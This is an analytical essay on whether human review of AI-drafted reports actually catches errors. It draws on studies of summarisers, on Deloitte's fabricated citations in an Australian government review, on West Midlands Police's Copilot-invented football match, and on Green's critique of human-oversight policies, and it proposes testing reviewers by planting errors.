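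Five humanitarian experts also compared the system's reports with those of SmartBook and a plain summariser, without knowing which system had produced each report. They liked the depth and organisation of the system's reports, but rated none of the three systems particularly highly for reliability. Decostanzi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that generative AI can produce accurate and verifiable reports autonomously. The experts' caution seems better founded, because nearly one claim in four lacked full support.

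The results also do not support handing the checking to a second model, although the paper calls such automated judgement a credible substitute for expert review. A model judged whether answers were relevant to their questions and reached an F1 score of 0.81 against human judgements, with recall of 97.1%, precision of 69.5% and overall agreement of 70.1%. Those figures imply that, of every 100 answers, people found about 66 relevant and the model accepted 64 of them. The model also accepted about 28 of the 34 that people had rejected, which makes it of little use as a reviewer despite its F1 score.

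### What few edits mean

Gangi Reddy and colleagues tested how much of a SmartBook draft an expert would change. An analyst with ten years' experience edited 94 randomly chosen summaries about the war in Ukraine until they met professional standards. The analyst removed 2.3% of the text and left 15% of the summaries unchanged. The researchers take this as evidence that the drafts are a valuable starting point.

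Very different reviews can produce the same number of corrections. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, three of them wrong, and the analyst finds and fixes all three. Another draft contains 15 wrong claims, and a hurried analyst finds and fixes only three. The first report ends up with no errors and the second with 12. Only an independent check of the claims the analysts left unchanged would reveal the difference, and the SmartBook study doesn't report one.

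Some of the paper's other results suggest that the summaries had more problems than the 2.3% implies. Of the problems the analyst found in the edited summaries, 18.6% were inaccuracies and 14.6% were irrelevant material. In a separate test, an automated checker found that the cited passages fully supported only 69.2% of the sentences. The checker may have wrongly rejected some sentences, and a sentence can be true even if its citation is poor. Still, so few deletions probably didn't remove every unsupported claim.

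The share of text removed is also a poor measure of error. An analyst who changes "rose" to "fell" in a 100-word summary replaces 1% of the words and reverses the meaning.

The analyst mostly added text, with insertions amounting to 49.6%. More than half of the problems were omissions of important information that was in the passages the model had received. Gangi Reddy and colleagues suggest that this could be a strength, because a model that writes less is less likely to go beyond its evidence. That may be so, but the analyst then has the harder job of finding what is missing.

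To help classify the problems, the analyst could see the passages that the system had picked out of the news, at most five per summary. Anything important in the rest of the coverage would have been much harder to notice, so the study probably undercounts omissions.

Analysts' additions also need checking. In one summary, the analyst added that swarms of cheap drones might mean Moscow was running low on long-range missiles. This may be a sensible reading of the evidence, but it is a new claim, and readers can't tell from the finished paragraph whether it came from a source or from the analyst's judgement.

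### Whether links to sources help

Linking each sentence to its source should make checking faster, because the analyst no longer has to search for the passage. SmartBook and Decostanzi and colleagues' system both provide these links, but neither team tested whether they help reviewers find errors. To test this properly, researchers would need to plant false claims in a report, give links to only half of the reviewers, and count how many errors each group caught and how many correct claims it made wrong.

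SmartBook's user study gives some idea of how people treat links to sources. Ten intelligence analysts, all from the military, examined the system's sources closely at first but checked them less as they got used to the system. Eight of the ten agreed that the information was accurate and reliable, although SmartBook's citations often failed to support the text by the automated checker's standard. For two Canadian officials who read such reports to make decisions, sources mattered less than getting information quickly in the right format.

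Readers may therefore treat a link as proof that someone has checked it. This would be a form of automation bias, and a link that looks right would make it worse. After writing an answer, the humanitarian system repairs doubtful citations by picking the retrieved document with the highest similarity score, 80% of which is based on shared keywords. The passage "gangway falls did not rise" shares nearly all its words with the claim that they did. A link chosen this way can lead to a passage on the right subject that contradicts the sentence citing it.

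Links probably help most when they open the exact passage and the analyst has to record whether it supports the claim. Neither links nor quotations shown beside assigned themes can help analysts find what the report left out.

Companies that sell drafting tools emphasise time saved, which does not show whether the reports are accurate. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that two of these companies claim AI cuts the time police spend on reports by 80% to 90%, and it describes both the benefits and the risks of such tools as "poorly understood". Officers who testify months later usually rely on the written report for the details. If an officer overlooks an error at first, people may later check her memory against the faulty report.

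### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that don't exist.

The errors entered while Deloitte was preparing the report for issue. In a letter released by the Australian Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that its team had already finished the review when it used AI tools for two "publishing related tasks", which were to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, the team gave a tool its draft citations and the full list of sources. Deloitte staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The department then accepted the report and paid for it.

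Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors in Deloitte's report, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) shows that a journalist wrote to the department on 22 August 2025 after hearing from a welfare academic. On six pages, the report cited two non-existent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she hadn't written them.

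Simply comparing the finished footnotes with the source list would probably have caught those books. It would have helped less with a reference to Terry Carney, who had published an article in the journal and issue cited, but under a different title. Correcting the title would not have been enough, because according to the journalist's email, Deloitte used the article to justify a recommendation about modular software design, when it actually argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

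The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but says nobody told it that AI had caused the citation errors. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance otherwise. The department also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Disclosure matters for review because an official who assumes a person compiled the footnotes has little reason to ask whether the cited books exist.

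Deloitte then carried out what it called a comprehensive independent review, under its chief risk officer, and issued a corrected report on 26 September. In its notice, the department described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". In its letter, Deloitte also listed a corrected account of the court case and an addition to the methodology disclosing the use of AI on the code. The firm maintained that none of this affected its findings. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department had asked it to repay A$97,587.11.

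The second review also missed errors. Paul Karp reported in the Australian Financial Review that the corrected version contained new citation errors. Two academics whose real work it cited questioned whether that work was relevant, and feared that Deloitte had merely replaced false references with real ones. If so, the firm had written its claims first and then looked for sources to attach to them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

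### The football match that never took place

The West Midlands case is closer to monitoring because it began with police collecting information about a possible threat. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group recommended that Aston Villa give no tickets to Maccabi fans. A police report of 24 October stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place.

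According to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, a member of the force told inspectors that the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The officer in charge of the tactical plan put it in the report, which was approved at the force's most senior level. Some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, which should have validated it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

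Members of Parliament were asking about the match by 1 December. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, denied that the force had used AI and blamed a Google search, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). He did not admit the use of Copilot until 14 January 2026, the day Cooke's letter appeared. According to a statement to the House of Commons on behalf of its Home Affairs Committee, in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the force hadn't yet authorised the use of AI and hadn't cross-checked the information with other sources. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of three officers, a member of staff and Guildford, who had by then left his post.

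The evidence doesn't show that the invented match caused the ban. The advisory group gave its advice on 16 October, eight days before the written report, and Cooke found that the police hadn't mentioned the match in their briefings to the group. However, he thought commanders would have had the false information in mind, and the group meant to use the written report to consider the question afresh.

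The match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed, and the only one he traced to AI. LBC reports that the parliamentary committee attributed some of the other claims to Copilot. Most of the eight distorted something real. The police wrote that the Dutch authorities had deployed 5,000 officers at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the person thrown into the water was a Maccabi fan.

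A reviewer who checked only whether the events in the report had happened would have removed the West Ham match and might have left the rest. To correct the claim about the river, she would have had to compare it with the Dutch reports, which the force already had. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs, had influenced the force's assessments. Reviewers who share the force's beliefs are less likely to check a claim that seems to confirm them.

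Reviewers can no longer check some claims against their sources. The force gathered information from Dutch commanders in a video meeting that nobody recorded. The officer who attended took handwritten notes, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. The participants' accounts of the meeting differ, and inspectors couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said.

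## When review is oversight in name only

Deloitte's staff checked the AI-generated citations and senior officers approved the West Midlands report, so both organisations could truthfully say that people had reviewed the work. Critics of government algorithms argue that human review often amounts to little more than this. Green (2021) made the case in detail in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after surveying 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents.

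Green wrote mainly about decisions on individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family for child neglect. Much of the software he discusses predicts what will happen to a person. Sorting incident reports is a different task, and some parts of his argument apply to it better than others.

### Green's argument

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and 14 stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, though none defines it precisely. Green's objection to all of them runs roughly as follows:

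1. Governments allow the use of risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People mostly can't do the oversight that the policies ask of them.
3. The condition therefore makes flawed tools seem safe without making them safe.
4. When a tool does harm, the leaders who chose it and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that people can in fact oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He also thinks blame would shift even if reviewers were good at their job, because promising careful checks draws attention away from the choice of tool. He doesn't conclude, though, that governments should drop human oversight or ban algorithms.

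### Whether people can do the checking

In a study that Green cites, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the advice of risk-scoring tools, but frequently they do so to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release. Green also points out that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it outperforms the staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

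Green's paper includes one clear counterexample. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined their decisions when some of the scores were wrong, and Green reports that the staff overrode many of the wrong scores.

Analysts who review reports have an advantage over judges, who can't check whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. An analyst who sees the label "crew fatigue" can read the report it describes. Comparing a quotation with its source is much easier than writing the paragraph around it. Green's claim that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one therefore applies less to wrong themes and invented references, which a careful reader can find, than to omissions, which are harder to find.

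The manual alternative to a flawed review may be equally flawed. DSIT's public record for Consult describes an early test in which two policy advisers each sorted 200 responses to each of three questions by theme. Their choices matched those of a senior adviser, whose answers counted as correct, 70% to 73% of the time, and matched each other's only 62% of the time. They also made 29 procedural mistakes in 1,200 responses, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place.

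A department that stopped using its tool would evidently still make many errors. But Consult matched the senior adviser only 62% of the time, so people were more accurate in this test. All these figures somewhat understate accuracy, since they give no credit for getting only some of a response's themes right.

Better design can also improve how people use a machine's advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment on risk predictions in which some participants saw the algorithm's advice every time and others saw it only in selected cases. The second group made more accurate predictions. Participants who saw the advice every time responded to it only weakly and often failed to notice when it would have helped them.

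An office could try something similar by showing the model's suggestions only for themes on which the model has done well in a blind audit. It is harder to predict which suggestions will help, and the confidence scores from the Department for Transport's tool didn't identify them. Green accepts that design and training can improve matters somewhat, and he calls the upper limit an open question. But he doubts that they can solve the problem, partly because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

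### Experiments with professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found a more complicated problem than simple deference to AI, which is what warnings about empty review usually assume. The participants weren't public officials, but officials make similar choices when they recruit staff.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked each participant to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either for a job or for a loan. About a third of the participants decided alone, and the rest saw grades from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality, while the other favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the second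 system could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair system showed no preference, and those who used the discriminatory system favoured men.

Yet participants followed both systems only loosely. Even when one applicant had a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed an aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. People can apparently reject much of a system's advice and still absorb its bias, so a department can't assume that analysts who often disagree with its model are free of its influence.

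Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, studied selective adherence, in which people follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

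The researchers later repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They suggested that a recent national scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but there is still little experimental evidence that officials adhere selectively.

Some experts hardly respond to an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment at a selective US college, where admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications. Each came with a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. On average, a more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

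This is evidence against the idea that experts simply do what the software recommends. It doesn't show that the officers were good at spotting bad scores, since people who ignore every score will also ignore the bad ones. An analyst who edits themes in a model's draft is in a different position, because whatever she doesn't change goes into the report.

### How the promise of review makes a tool acceptable

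Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. To address its doubts about the tool's errors and biases, the court relied on the judge's discretion and required a list of warnings with each score. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

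Green finds this reasoning circular. The score is only worth using if it can change a defendant's sentence, so it has to be good enough to do that, and a judge's discretion doesn't make the score any better.

DSIT's record for Consult contains a milder version of the same reasoning. It lists as a risk that nobody can easily explain how a commercial model reached its conclusions. The mitigation it lists is that staff will use Consult as an aid, combine its output with their own expertise, and be able to change the themes. Green would ask for evidence that staff do this well enough to offset the risk. The Incubator for AI has published tests of Consult's accuracy, so the case for the tool doesn't rest only on a promise of review, but those tests don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed.

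With the ferry office's weaker model, 20% of reports were wrong before review and 9.6% were wrong afterwards. An office could reasonably reject the first error rate and accept the second, so Green goes too far when he suggests that a tool unfit for use without oversight is probably unfit for use with it. However, the office would have to know the error rate after review, which offices rarely measure.

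His evidence on this point consists of court rulings and official statements. They show how governments defend tools they want to use, but not how often the promise of review leads an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected.

### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. According to Green, the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the people who had used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer.

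Suppose that means 96 of every 100 suggested matches are wrong, and that a very good detective rejects 90% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. She would accept about ten wrong matches and four right ones, so roughly 70% of those she accepted would still be wrong. The detective in Detroit should have investigated further, but no realistic amount of care would have made that system reliable, and the people who chose it were responsible for that.

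Blame doesn't always fall only on junior staff. In the West Midlands, the watchdog is investigating the former chief constable as well as junior colleagues, and Deloitte repaid part of its fee. But both cases attracted heavy press coverage, which an error in a routine quarterly report might not.

Defenders of human review reply, with some reason, that a named person keeps a decision open to challenge. Parliament could question the West Midlands chief constable, for example, but not Copilot. Being answerable may also make people more careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias.

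The benefit of naming someone depends on who is named. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to an automated process doesn't by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't use that person to deflect accountability. An analyst whose manager allows her 20 seconds per report can't fairly be held solely responsible for the errors she misses. The office should also name the manager who chose the tool, accepted its error rate and set the time for review.

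### How far a report resembles a decision

People usually find out when an official refuses them a benefit, and they can often appeal, but a deckhand whose report the model filed under the wrong theme will probably never know. DSIT writes in its record, "No decisions are made by the tool, so no appeals process exists." That is true of a tool that sorts consultation responses, but it also means few people outside the department can notice a sorting error. Internal checks therefore matter more for such tools, even though each error usually does less harm.

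A report can also come close to being a decision. A police assessment influenced whether football fans could attend a match. If a hotline's software marks a complaint as low priority, that label in effect helps determine that nobody will investigate it soon.

Green would decide how much an algorithm should do based on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. He would rely mainly on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement in these cases could make the results worse. He would leave the decision to people when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In mixed cases, he would keep human decisions unless tests show that the algorithm improves them.

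Assigning 4,000 reports to 25 agreed themes needs fairly little discretion. Green's scheme would allow a well-tested model to do that with light supervision, which is close to what the Department for Transport recommends. Choosing the themes and deciding what to do about tired crews need more discretion. Green also expects access to an algorithm's code and training data before calling it trustworthy. The Incubator for AI has published Consult's code, but the commercial model it runs on is closed.

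### What the rules cover

Most of the legal duties apply to decisions about people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A count of themes in a consultation is hardly such a decision. A token human check doesn't exempt an automated process that does make such decisions. The UK's data protection regulator said in 2020 guidance, which Green quotes, that human input must be "meaningful" and not a rubber stamp.

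The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Gaudeul and colleagues summarise Article 14 as requiring human oversight to prevent and minimise risks to fundamental rights. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

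The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on its scope and the specific task it performs. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2025), gives decisions about who receives public benefits or asylum as examples of sensitive uses. On that basis, a tool that counts the themes in a public consultation about benefits is probably not high-risk. The same software might be high-risk if a department used it to summarise one claimant's file for the official who decides the claim. An office would therefore need to examine each use separately, and a new use of the same software could bring new duties.

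Rules elsewhere make a similar distinction. When Green surveyed them, Canada required a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and Washington State required "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involved facial recognition. As he describes them, neither rule would cover a tool that only sorts text for a report.

The UK publishes transparency records for tools like Consult, with entries for human review, training and appeals. The public can see from these that a review exists, but Consult's entries give no detection rate, and the only training they list is a statement users must read before they start. A department can fill in every entry truthfully without knowing whether its reviewers catch any errors.

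None of the policies in Green's survey required an agency to test whether people could oversee an algorithm before the agency used it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine have called for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Why a low rate of changes proves nothing

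Green cites guidance from European and UK regulators suggesting that decisions should count as fully automated if people almost always accept an algorithm's output. Frequent agreement is a reasonable cause for concern, but how often reviewers change the output can't establish whether their oversight is real.

Suppose three ferry offices each review 4,000 reports, and the analysts in each office change 120 of them, or 3%.

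| | Wrong before review | Errors fixed | False corrections | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 800 | 120 | 0 | 680 |
| Office C | 120 | 20 | 100 | 200 |

Office A's review is perfect, Office B's misses 85% of the errors, and Office C's does more harm than good. An inspector who counted only the changes would think all three reviews were the same.

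A high rate of changes is no better as evidence. If the model is wrong on 120 reports and the analysts change 400, at least 280 of the changed reports were already right. A rule that made analysts reject a minimum share of the output would push them towards changing correct reports. Green makes a similar point about official calls for more overrides, noting that people often override algorithms when they shouldn't.

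### Testing whether a review works

An office can measure its detection rate directly by planting errors. It takes old reports whose correct themes it already knows, gives some of them wrong labels, and slips them into the analysts' queue. It can plant as many errors as it needs, whereas a random audit of an accurate model turns up too few to measure detection well.

Suppose an agency plants 100 errors, of which 50 are wrong themes and 50 are missing themes. The analysts catch 40 of the wrong themes (80%) and 15 of the missing ones (30%). With only 50 missing themes in the test, the true detection rate for them could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, but the analysts are clearly worse at catching missing themes than wrong ones.

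The office can then combine these rates with a blind sample. Suppose the sample shows that three quarters of the model's errors are missing themes, and that analysts wrongly change 2% of its correct answers. The analysts would catch about 43% of all the model's errors, but by the formula for error after review, they would need to catch 65% for a model this accurate. Checking every report would therefore raise the error rate from 3% to about 3.7%, even if the analysts were conscientious.

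Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the result will mean little. The office could copy the kinds of mistakes its earlier audits found. It should plant them a few at a time, because 100 in a single batch of 4,000 would nearly double the number of errors, and analysts who keep finding errors may read more carefully than usual. It needs a list of the planted items so it can remove them before anyone counts the themes. It shouldn't alter the labels on new reports, because an analyst could then miss a real lifeboat fault.

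Analysts should see how accurate their reviews are, because an analyst who learns that she misses 70% of the themes the AI left out can change how she reads. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

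For the blind sample, two analysts should label the same randomly drawn reports without seeing the model's answers or each other's, and a more senior colleague can settle their disagreements. At least one of the two should be someone who doesn't normally review the model's output. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, people who constantly saw an algorithm's advice learned to imitate it, even in the predictions they made before seeing the advice for a new case. A regular reviewer's blind labels may therefore repeat some of the model's mistakes, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

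Time per item is easy to record, but it can only show that a review was bad, not that it was good. If an analyst approves a 300-word report in ten seconds, she hasn't read it, since reading it would take over a minute at an ordinary speed. The office should compare each time with the item's length, because a median such as the 19 seconds in the DWP trial of Consult is hard to judge without knowing how long the items were.

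The last thing to test is whether the person who signs off a report can reject it in practice, because a formal rule isn't enough. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how US judges respond to a risk-scoring tool, one judge said judges had been asked to defer to it. Their training had told them that they kept the final say, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. The judge had taken this as a stronger instruction than it was.

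An inspector could ask when someone last refused to sign a report, why they refused, and what happened next. If nobody ever has, the reports may all have been good, so the inspector should also look at what a refusal would involve. Someone would have to redo the work, which requires staff who can still sort reports by hand and a deadline that leaves them enough time.
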